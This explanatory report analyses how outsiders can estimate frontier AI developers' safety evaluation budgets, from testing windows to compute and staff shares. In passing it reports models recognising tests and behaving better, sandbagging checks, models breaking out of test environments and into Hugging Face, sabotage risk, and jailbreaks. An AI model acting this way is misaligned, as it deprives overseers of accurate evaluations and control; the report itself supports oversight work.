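# Safety evaluation budgets at frontier AI developers, and what outsiders can see of them

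## What safety evaluation involves and what it costs

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model, or the safeguards around it, to find out whether the model could cause serious harm. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, test a new model before they use or release it. They usually report the results in a system card, a document published with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. Many also have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Developers give part of the work to external evaluators, outside organisations that test their models or review their evidence.

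The time for this work seems to have shrunk. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation made with an AI model's help and then spot-checked, reports that outside testers had snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent eight days on pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference may mean that OpenAI cut its testing, as the Financial Times reported in 2025. Testers have since complained more widely, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes some who now get days where they used to get weeks.

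These two figures don't settle the matter. The two and a half months is inferred from the start of testing and the launch date, and OpenAI did not state how long any single tester had. The eight days apply only to one organisation working on one risk. Neither figure covers the work of OpenAI's own staff.

A developer's evaluation budget consists of calendar time, staff time, computing power and money. Outsiders most often see the testing window, which is the calendar time between a tester's first access to a model and the decision the test is meant to inform. They can learn little from it about the rest of the budget.

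### Capabilities, conduct and safeguards

Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its developers' wishes. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI research. In a test named Internal Research Debugging, OpenAI gives a model the code and logs of failed research experiments and asks it to find the cause, according to the system card that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A high score is a warning because a model that can do this work could speed up the development of its successors.

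Conduct evaluations test how a model behaves, whatever its abilities. OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate headings for obeying restrictions and respecting warnings. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes another method, which is to place a candidate model in realistic conversations and watch for unwanted behaviour. These tests are less informative when a model can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, because it may then behave better than it would in use. OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the same number of conduct tests may yield less information about the newer model.

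Safeguard evaluations test the model's refusals, the filters on its inputs and outputs, and the monitors. Testers might write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a refusal, and count how many succeed. When OpenAI did this for the GPT-6.2 models, it found them less resistant than before and changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

A developer can expand one kind of testing while trimming another, so a single figure for "testing" is hard to interpret. This is a reason to compare system cards section by section. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for capabilities, safeguards and internal use.

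### One evaluation from start to finish

To test whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, for example, staff first work out who would attack, what they would attack, and which part of the job a model might supply. Then they build tasks, perhaps simulated networks with planted weaknesses and a program that scores each attempt. This is slow specialist work, but none of it requires the new model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests. A short testing period is much less of a problem for a team that has already built its tasks.

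Next the testers need a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in training. It may differ from the version the developer releases, especially if the testing window is long. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change a good deal over 20 business days, so early testers may end up with careful results about a model that nobody will use. Developers can spread their tests over several versions. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, describes how Anthropic checked that model for refusals and for deliberate underperformance on dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic sampled 1,000 transcripts from two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

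The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools or further training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as using five to twenty times more training compute would have. Doing too little of it is tempting and hard to detect, because a poorly elicited model gets a low score, which looks like evidence that the model is safe. Anthropic acknowledged that it had under-elicited Opus 4.6 in one sabotage test, enough to weaken its confidence in the result.

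Some developers try to elicit a model's full capabilities only if early results give them reason to. One safety framework commits its developer to in-depth tests with fine-tuning and tools if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this commitment and gives the framework 50% on this point, partly because the developer had not tied its elicitation to the effort a real attacker would make. Under such a rule, a short evaluation may just mean that the preliminary tests found no hazardous capability, possibly because they were too weak to detect one.

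The cost of the computing power needed to run the tasks varies enormously. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts by AI agents (models that act through software tools), across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is a little under two dollars an attempt, but a single pass through one of the benchmarks with a frontier model can cost $2,829. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which uses a later copy of the same data, reports 242 full passes for roughly $46,000, or $190 each. Near the low end, *Risky-Bench* (2026) ran about 1,000 safety tasks on each of seven agents for an estimated $1,500, although its token counts and prices imply a figure closer to $2,400. All of these are costs to outside researchers, not frontier developers, and most of the benchmarks measure ordinary skills rather than safety.

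A higher cost also doesn't prove that a test was more thorough. Hugging Face also reports that costs on identical tasks varied 33-fold, and that the software around the model was a main cause. But too small a budget can make a model look less capable than it is. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the cap on how much compute an agent may use changed the capability measured, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate newer models. A developer that gives each new model the same compute per task may therefore be testing less well each time. Limited computing access also reduces the time external evaluators have for testing. Axios reports that they often share one rate-limited connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish.

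After an agent test, someone has to read the transcripts, which record each instruction, comment and tool call. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* mentions thousands of them, each as long as dozens of pages. Two thousand transcripts of thirty pages each would total 60,000 pages, so testers read a sample or have another model do the first reading. The reading matters because a test can be broken in ways the pass rate doesn't show. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists software bugs that make a task unsolvable, and agents that would have done better with more preparation.

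Testers also need something to compare a score with, usually human performance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time a human expert would need for the cyber tasks and compares the chemistry and biology results with an expert baseline. Finding and paying those experts can take longer than running the model, but testers can do it months ahead and reuse the baseline.

The last steps are the write-up and the decision. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. If the testing window closes before the advisory group meets, the findings cannot affect the decision.

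By the nature of the work, the steps draw on the budget roughly like this:

| Step | Draws mostly on | Possible before the final model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the threat | Staff time | Yes |
| Build tasks | Staff time, money | Yes |
| Obtain a checkpoint | Calendar time | Early versions only |
| Elicit | Staff time, computing power | Partly; the final model needs a fresh attempt |
| Run the tasks | Computing power, calendar time | As a rehearsal |
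| Read transcripts | Staff time | Only those from early versions |
| Compare with humans | Money, staff time | Yes, the human half |
| Write up | Staff time | Partly |
| Decide | Calendar time | No |

### Spending that resembles evaluation

Developers tend to talk about safety as one effort and to report their figures the same way. In August 2026, OpenAI grouped monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce each other. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports the company's estimate that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power of the activity it covers. That extra computing power is used to watch models while they work, which is separate from safety evaluation. Safety research is also separate from evaluation. Training a model to remember its instructions for longer is meant to improve the model, but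 someone still has to test whether it did.

Computer security measures can also delay testing. OpenAI said that stricter security for its research environments had caused significant costs and delays, and that many workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to upgraded systems. If some of those workloads were evaluations, the testing period grew longer because testers had to wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise says that its new safety requirements slow releases, but slower releases alone are not evidence of additional testing.

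Spending can usefully be counted as safety evaluation if it produces a finding about the model in question, or its safeguards, that could change a decision. Some items will also serve other purposes. When OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of their isolated test environments, it is both doing security work and evaluating a safeguard.

Staff counts have the same problem, since a team's name is a poor guide to who does the testing. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which evaluated severe risks, and moved senior members elsewhere. OpenAI denied this. Its spokesperson said in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) that research leaders for each risk area now report to the head of safety. Under either account, the number of people doing evaluations could have risen or fallen.

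### Deadlines before the release date

Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model for its own work, often starts well before public release. OpenAI divides development into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says it requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Employees can give an internally deployed model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and company infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same policy. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* also warns of sabotage, because models now write much of the code that goes into their successors.

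The release date is only the last of several deadlines for testing. Two developers could each test a model for the four weeks before release, but one might keep it from staff until testing ends while the other gives it to them on the first day. The second would have decided to let staff use the model before doing any testing. Some deadlines are even earlier. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its highest threshold, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. A test that detects the capability a week before launch would be far too late to meet that requirement. Testing itself can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

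### Less time, less work, or too little

People who say that a developer "cut testing" may mean that it spent less time on testing, did less work, or did too little. Dates can show whether it spent less time, but showing that it did less work requires figures for staff hours, test runs or computing power. Whether the testing was sufficient depends on what it could have missed and how much harm a miss would do, and testing can be insufficient even when nothing was cut. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited use.

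A developer can shorten its testing window and still do more evaluation work. Suppose it tests one model for eight weeks with four people working full time. That takes 160 person-days, including 60 for building tasks. It then tests its next model for two weeks with twelve people, which takes 120 person-days. Six colleagues built the tasks for that model over the previous three weeks, which took another 90 person-days and brought the total to 210.

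| | Earlier model | Next model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window (working days) | 40 | 10 |
| Building tasks (person-days) | 60 | 90 |
| Testing the model (person-days) | 100 | 120 |
| Total staff time (person-days) | 160 | 210 |

The testing window has shrunk by three quarters, but total staff time has risen by 31%. A reporter could correctly write that testing time had collapsed, and a company spokesperson could correctly say that the developer had never put more work into testing. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they argue that longer access means more expert hours. This assumption is reasonable for a small external evaluator with a fixed team, but a developer can add people.

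It is unclear whether the 210 person-days were enough. A five-day agent run takes five days even with twelve testers, and if they find something alarming on the ninth day, they have one day left to investigate it. The new model may also be capable enough to need twice as much testing. But the earlier team may have had its answer by the third week and spent the other five weeks confirming it.

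## Calculating the share of staff, computing power and money

Outsiders rarely get a total like those 210 person-days. When developers or their critics put a number on safety effort, it is often a share, such as 6% of computing power. A share is easier to disclose because it doesn't give away how large the company's operations are. The formula is short:

share = safety effort ÷ total effort

Anyone calculating the share has to make three choices. Safety effort can mean evaluation only, or all safety work, including alignment research (getting models to act as their developers intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them). Total effort can mean the whole company or only its research. Both can be measured as stocks (amounts on a given day) or flows (amounts used over a period).

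The choice between measuring a stock and measuring a flow is the easiest to overlook. A developer with 30 evaluators on 31 December has a stock of 30, but if half of them started at the beginning of October and the rest worked all year, the team did only 18.75 evaluator-years of work that year. For computing power, the stock is the chips available to a team and the flow is the chip-hours it uses. For money, a company can spend less than the budget it announces.

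### One developer, four percentages

Suppose a developer employs 3,000 people, 900 of them in research. Those 900 include 90 safety researchers and another 30 people who do safety evaluation.

| | Share of all 3,000 staff | Share of the 900 research staff |
|---|---|---|
| All safety staff (120) | 4% | 13.3% |
| Evaluators only (30) | 1% | 3.3% |

All four percentages are correct. The company could say that more than one in eight of its researchers work on safety, and a critic could say that one employee in a hundred tests models for danger.

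Of the four figures, 3.3% is the most useful for judging whether testing has kept up with development, because it compares evaluators with the research staff who make the models that need testing. The whole-company share also changes for reasons unrelated to testing. If the developer hired 1,000 salespeople, its evaluators would drop from 1% of staff to 0.75%, even though testing had not changed.

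A developer's reported share can also change because it has adopted a new definition, even if its effort is the same. A rise from 4% one year to 13.3% the next may only mean that the developer switched from dividing by all staff to dividing by researchers.

### Growth in testing and in everything else

Suppose the same developer doubles its evaluators, triples its research staff, and increases the number of models it tests each year from 4 to 12.

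| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 30 | 60 | +100% |
| Research staff | 900 | 2,700 | +200% |
| Evaluators' share of research staff | 3.3% | 2.2% | −33% |
| Models tested a year | 4 | 12 | +200% |
| Evaluator-years per model | 7.5 | 5 | −33% |

The developer can truthfully announce that it has doubled its evaluation staff, although they now spend a third less time on each model. Their share of research staff has also fallen by a third, but the two declines match only because research staff and the number of models both happened to triple. If the developer had kept testing four models a year, the share would still have fallen to 2.2%, but evaluator time per model would have doubled to 15 person-years.

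The share of resources a company gives to safety evaluation is better evidence of its priorities than of how thoroughly it tests. The number of evaluator-years per model is a better measure of thoroughness, but it doesn't account for how much testing each model needs. A minor update to a model that testers already know may need far less than a model with new and dangerous abilities.

Safety's share can also rise without any extra safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power a week, 6 of them for safety, and then pauses a training run that was using 40. Safety's share rises from 6% to 10%, but safety work still uses 6 units. Outsiders have reason to be wary of any increase in share reported without the absolute amount, particularly if the company has just cut back on something else.

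### Anthropic's one-week measurement

The most informative available figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. The paper proposes that developers track how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate computing power. It also gives Anthropic's own results.

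Anthropic examined its computing power use for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 and found that about 6% of what it used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). The article lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation as examples of safety work. In the formula, the numerator is all safety work and the denominator is research and development, both measured as flows over one week.

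When computing power advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and it calls the result conservative for that reason, Soni reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Press accounts disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni, Infobae and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describe it as safety's share of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. Bloomberg's Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that 6% to 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing power, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety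 work.

Soni's reading is probably right. Ghaffary's range is consistent with it if the lower figure is for all research and the upper one is for research by AI. Her word "monitoring" looks like a mistake, because Anthropic measures the oversight of agents separately. No other outlet shares EconoTimes's reading, which was published more than five weeks after the others.

If Soni is right, some arithmetic follows. Let *a* be the fraction of research computing power that went to AI-driven work, and *r* safety's share of the rest. Then:

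0.12*a* + *r*(1 − *a*) = 0.06

If AI-driven work took a tenth of the computing power, safety got 5.3% of the remainder. If it took a quarter, safety got 4%. If it took half, safety got none of the remainder, so AI-driven work can't have taken much more than half. The 12% therefore describes only part of Anthropic's research, and quoting it alone overstates safety's share, because less than 6% of the computing power for the rest went to safety.

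The share of Anthropic's researchers who work on safety could be much larger than 6%. Business Today, citing Anthropic's report, notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power, and Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a very large model.

A single week is also a small sample. Large training runs start and stop, and evaluations tend to cluster before a release. The share could be low during a big training run and higher in a quieter week, even with no change in the company's plans. Anthropic could address this by publishing the same measurement regularly, which, according to Business Today, Anthropic also wants other developers to do. Until then, readers can't tell from the 6% figure whether safety's share is rising or falling. Anthropic also expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

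Outsiders cannot yet verify the classification themselves. Anthropic plans to bring in embedded evaluators, who are external evaluators working inside the company. They would have access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and would monitor figures like these. Their most useful check would be on how staff classified borderline projects, since those decisions could change the result considerably.

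The sorting matters even more for evaluation, because many evaluations measure both how dangerous a model is and how capable it is. A test of whether a model can debug failed research experiments does both, and under Anthropic's rule the computing power for such a test could count as capability work. Evaluation is only one part of safety work, but its share of computing power could still exceed 6%, because some of it may fall outside that figure. There is no way to tell how much lies inside it.

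### From computing power to money

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the AI industry, has broken down the spending of Minimax, Z.ai and Anthropic. Minimax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that had to publish detailed accounts before going public in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from The Information's reporting on the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

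| Millions of dollars (share of expenses) | Anthropic, 2025 | Minimax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for research and development | 4,100 (42%) | 142 (45%) | 183 (59%) |
| Computing power for serving customers | 2,700 (28%) | 38 (12%) | 9 (3%) |
| Staff | 2,900 (30%), including other costs | 48 (15%) | 72 (23%) |
| Other | Included under staff | 86 (27%) | 48 (15%) |
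| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The breakdown has no line for safety. The cost of an evaluation would be split among its other lines, with test runs under research computing power, evaluators' pay under staff, and perhaps a contract with an outside tester under other costs. Anthropic has since filed a share prospectus, as thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* mentions, but US accounting rules require companies to report total research and development spending, not safety spending.

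Epoch AI's numbers show that a company could report spending 6% or 2.5% on the same safety work, depending on the denominator. If Anthropic had devoted 6% of its research computing power to safety throughout 2025, it would have spent $246 million on that computing power. That is 3.6% of its spending on all computing power and 2.5% of its total expenses. The $246 million is not a reliable figure for Anthropic's safety spending, because the calculation applies a share from one week in July 2026 to the previous year's costs and leaves out the pay of safety staff.

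Because computing power costs so much, it also tends to dominate any share calculated in money. Suppose the invented developer pays $1 million a year for each of its 900 research staff and $4 billion for research computing power. Its 120 safety staff cost $120 million, and if they use 6% of the computing power, that costs another $240 million. Safety then gets $360 million out of $4.9 billion:

| Measured in | Safety's share of research |
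|---|---|
| Staff | 13.3% |
| Computing power | 6% |
| Money | 7.3% |

If the developer moved another 120 researchers into safety, the staff share would double to 26.7%, but the money share would only reach 9.8%. Spending is an especially poor measure of changes in evaluation, because much of the work consists of people building tasks and reading transcripts, and a developer could lose half its evaluators with barely any change in its accounts.

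### OpenAI's percentages

OpenAI's best-known recent figure is the compute overhead of about 20% for its safety monitoring. According to Constantin (*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, 2026), the monitoring covers the riskiest work, and OpenAI says it won't pass the cost on to customers.

To turn this overhead into a share of all computing power, an outsider would need to know how much of the work the system covers. If that fraction is *c*, monitoring's share of the new total is:

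0.2*c* ÷ (1 + 0.2*c*)

Monitoring takes 2% of all computing power if it covers a tenth of the work, 4.8% if it covers a quarter, and 16.7% if it covers everything. The last figure is below 20% because the computing power used for monitoring also adds to the total.

OpenAI's 20% and Anthropic's 6% don't show that OpenAI is more than three times as committed to safety, because OpenAI's figure covers monitoring, Anthropic's covers safety work within research, and the two have different denominators. Soni reports that Anthropic also monitors its agents. It had about 30,000 of them doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, and it screened every action before they carried it out. If Anthropic published the computing power used for that screening as a percentage of the agents' own, outsiders could at least compare it with OpenAI's 20%, though neither percentage would measure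 evaluation.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. "Resources" could mean people, chips or money.

A percentage would be of limited use unless outsiders also knew safety's share before and after the change, and what total the company divided by. Suppose a developer says that 5% to 10% of its computing power has moved to safety. If safety had 5% before, it now has 10% to 15%, or two to three times its earlier share. But the company might mean that safety now gets 5% to 10% in total, in which case the share may hardly have changed. It might also be counting only research computing power. Transfers of staff, like those the Financial Times reported at OpenAI that month, raise the same questions.

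The pause makes the August shift even harder to interpret. Constantin reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research systems against attack and ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Safety's share would have risen because there was less training, even if OpenAI did no more testing than before. OpenAI may also have done more testing, but outsiders could measure any increase only if it published how much computing power its tests used before and during the pause.

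In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, which summarises a later New Yorker profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also mentions disbanded safety teams and an allegation that the company scaled back safety measures, but gives no amounts.

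OpenAI's pledge would have guaranteed less than it seemed to, even if the company had kept it. It covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had on one date in 2023. If the total had then grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2% of the new total. The pledge was also for alignment research, so OpenAI could have kept it without evaluating any new models.

The Fortune report also shows that an announced share is weaker evidence than a record of use, because someone still has to hand out the chips. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told the paper that executives often refused researchers who didn't work on language models, or gave them too little to validate their research. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the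 wider claim that the company was neglecting long-term research, saying that "long-term, foundational research" accounts for most of its computing power and investment. This is also an announced share, and Chen didn't define the category, which could include a great deal of work on making models more capable.

### Counting people and papers from outside

When a company publishes nothing, outsiders can try to count what they can see. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people at most. Olson calls this a rough estimate, and it is best treated as an order of magnitude.

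Her comparison is less convincing than her count. She finds that investment in safety roles looks like a rounding error beside the money spent on making systems more powerful, but a large part of that money buys computing power. If 300 safety staff cost $1 million each, the $300 million total would be about 3% of what Anthropic alone spent in 2025. Most groups of employees would look small beside that spending, including many of the people who build the models. It would be fairer to compare safety staff with research staff, or the computing power used for safety with that used for research.

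Outsiders also usually have to count staff by job title, so they miss engineers who test models as part of a broader job, as well as contractors, external evaluators and AI agents. Their counts seldom separate evaluators from safety researchers, which in the invented developer would be the difference between 30 people and 120. If someone repeated the same count every year, the trend could still be informative even if each year's figure was wrong, provided that companies didn't rename their jobs.

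Publications are easier to count than staff. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected the titles and dates of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. OpenAI's posts went back to 2016 and Anthropic's to 2021, but DeepMind's index began in 2023. Finke used a Google model, Gemini-Flash-3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no and fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time.

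The trends didn't match the companies' reputations. OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling. Finke took this as a sign that Anthropic's reputation as the safety-minded company dates mostly from around 2023, and thought people judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data hardly support a ranking. Finke also says that although the study's measurements are accurate, it is doubtful how well what he measured relates to what he wanted to know.

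Readers also found reasons to doubt the trends. One pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't included. Suppose 30 of Anthropic's 86 posts were about safety, or 35%. If the other site held 40 more safety posts, the share would be 70 out of 126, or 56%. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts there over time, that alone could make the measured share fall. Finke accepted the point and said he would need to make a second version.

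Another reader pointed out that developers rarely publish research that would help competitors build better frontier models, but many are willing to publish safety research. Safety's share of publications would then be higher than its share of the work, perhaps by a lot, and more data from the same sources wouldn't correct this. DeepMind, however, also publishes a good deal of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers safety's share of its publications.

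Rounding the probabilities may also affect the results. If the model gives a title a 40% chance of being about safety, 35% capabilities and 25% something else, the study counts it as not about safety, even though safety is the most likely category. The study also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a team a year. Finke suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would come closer to measuring effort.

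None of this would make it a measure of how much evaluation a developer does. A developer can publish a paper on a new testing method and then barely use it. It can also spend months testing a model and report all the results in a system card, which a research index might not include.

### What developers could publish instead

The best alternative comes from GovAI, a research organisation that studies how to govern AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and what follows from it. Four of them concern resources, and a developer could divide each one between safety and everything else:

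| Metric | What a split would add | Difficulty for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher headcount | Number of evaluators | Relatively low |
| How researchers spend their time | Evaluation by people outside the evaluation team | Somewhat higher |
| Distribution of computing power | Computing power for test runs | Relatively low |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether computing power is replacing staff | Relatively low |

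The difficulty ratings are from Chan and colleagues, but the splits go beyond their proposal, which is about automation. They suggest that outsiders start with headcount and computing power, because public sources have some usable information on both.

How researchers spend their time is probably the most revealing of the four for evaluation. Suppose 30 evaluators spend 60% of their time on testing, and 200 other researchers spend 5% of theirs. Together they do the work of 28 full-time evaluators, 18 from the team and 10 from elsewhere. If the developer dissolved the team and everyone else doubled their testing time, the number of evaluators would fall from 30 to zero, but the testing work would fall only from 28 full-time equivalents to 20. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting this data with time-tracking software, and staff would have to record evaluation separately from other safety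 work.

Capital's share matters because agents can do some of the work that people used to do. If a developer replaces half its evaluators with agents, its evaluation effort appears to shrink when measured by headcount but grow when measured by computing costs. Chan and colleagues recommend using their metrics together, since each can make up for weaknesses in the others.

They also say that safety may be harder to speed up with AI than capabilities, because progress in safety is harder to measure. If so, safety work could fall behind even at a developer that kept a constant 6% of its computing power on safety.

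Companies may not want to publish any of this, since it could reveal commercial plans. Chan and colleagues suggest sharing sensitive metrics only with auditors or key government officials, and they want governments to develop confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would be of little use to someone investigating a single company, because the total would rise if one developer halved its evaluation budget while another doubled an equally large one.

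None of the published figures currently isolates safety evaluation. A developer could change that by publishing, for each model, the staff-years spent on safety testing and the chip-hours the tests used. Outsiders could then compare these figures with the previous model's to see whether the work had grown or shrunk, without knowing the developer's total staff time or computing power.

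## Reconstructing testing time from published documents

Until developers publish figures like these, outsiders mostly have to work with calendar time. They can partly reconstruct it from the dates in system cards, company posts and news reports, usually only as a range.

### How to date a testing window

The first step is to list six dates for the model:

1. the day the developer saved the checkpoint it tested
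2. the day staff first used the model for their own work
3. the day evaluators got access
4. the day the company decided to release the model
5. the day of the release
6. the day the system card came out

Next, mark each one as stated, inferred or missing. A stated date comes from the developer or a tester. An inferred date is one that other evidence narrows to a range, and a missing date has no useful evidence behind it. The testing window then has two limits:

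shortest window = earliest possible decision − latest possible first access

longest window = latest possible decision − earliest possible first access

Suppose a developer writes that testers got a model "in early May" and that its leaders approved the release in the week of 5 to 11 June. If "early May" means any day from 1 to 10 May, the testing window could be as short as 26 days (10 May to 5 June) or as long as 41 days (1 May to 11 June). If the previous model had a window of 35 days, a reader can't tell from these dates whether testing time rose or fell.

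The order of events helps narrow the ranges. Testers can't have had a checkpoint before it existed, and they must have had it by the time they reported a result. The company must have made its decision by release day. The system card's date is less useful because a developer can keep testing after release and add the results later.

Outsiders often have to calculate more than one testing time for the same model. A developer's own staff usually get access before external evaluators, who sometimes state how long they had. Developers also tend to decide to let employees use a model before they decide to release it. If testers spent eight weeks on an early checkpoint and four days on the final one, both figures are correct, and an outsider should report both.

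### Two OpenAI models

GPT-6 Astra is a good test of the procedure because OpenAI discussed the model publicly before releasing it. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra would reach the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that the company had run more evaluations since that assessment and now believed Astra met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI released the model and published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

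| Event | Date for GPT-6 Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tested checkpoint | Some version by 7 August | Inferred |
| First internal use | Before release | Missing |
| Evaluators' access | OpenAI's own staff by 7 August | Inferred |
| Release decision | By 3 September | Inferred |
| Release | 3 September | Stated |
| System card | 3 September | Stated |

If OpenAI decided to release Astra on the day it came out, its staff had at least 27 days with some version of the model. But the company was already describing the safeguards for the release by 1 September. A decision on that day would reduce the minimum to 25 days, and an earlier one would reduce it further. The maximum is unknown because the table doesn't show when testing began. The released version may also be newer than the one OpenAI assessed in early August, and if so, testers had less time with it.

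Published dates may understate the testing time for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a security incident on 20 September, according to IT之家. If the halt began that day, it ended around 1 October. If OpenAI trained the released version entirely after the halt, testers had it for at most 47 days. But some of the work may have started earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorisation. Staff could have reused tests they had built for that model.

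The evidence suggests a testing window of at least 25 days for the first model and perhaps at most 47 for the second. Both windows could have been 35 days, or either could have been longer than the other, so these dates don't show whether testing time was cut or increased.

Developers sometimes state a duration without dates. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards, testing them under pressure and strengthening them. That implies at least two weeks, but it combines testing with repairs and covers only the safeguards. OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of partners and wrote in the card for that preview that testing would continue, so the testing window was shorter before the preview than before general release.

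### What system cards disclose

A card can contain more than dates. The table below records five items for recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and for an older one from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that disclosed much less. Items marked "To check" may be missing, but confirming that requires a search of the whole card, including its appendices.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Google: Gemini 3.7 Flash | DeepSeek: R1 (biology and chemistry only) |
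|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing dates | Order of some steps, without dates | To check | To check | No tests reported |
| Checkpoint tested | To check | To check; one card covers two models | To check | No tests reported |
| Number of runs | Over 54,000 tasks in one simulation | To check | To check | No tests reported |
| Staff hours | To check | To check | To check | No tests reported |
| Tests omitted | Two, with a reason | To check | To check; some sections refer to an earlier card | All |

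The DeepSeek column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of seven developers in July 2025. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no reported biological or chemical tests for R1 and more than ten for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. DeepSeek may have run tests that it didn't publish, so the procedure leaves R1's testing window unknown rather than zero days.

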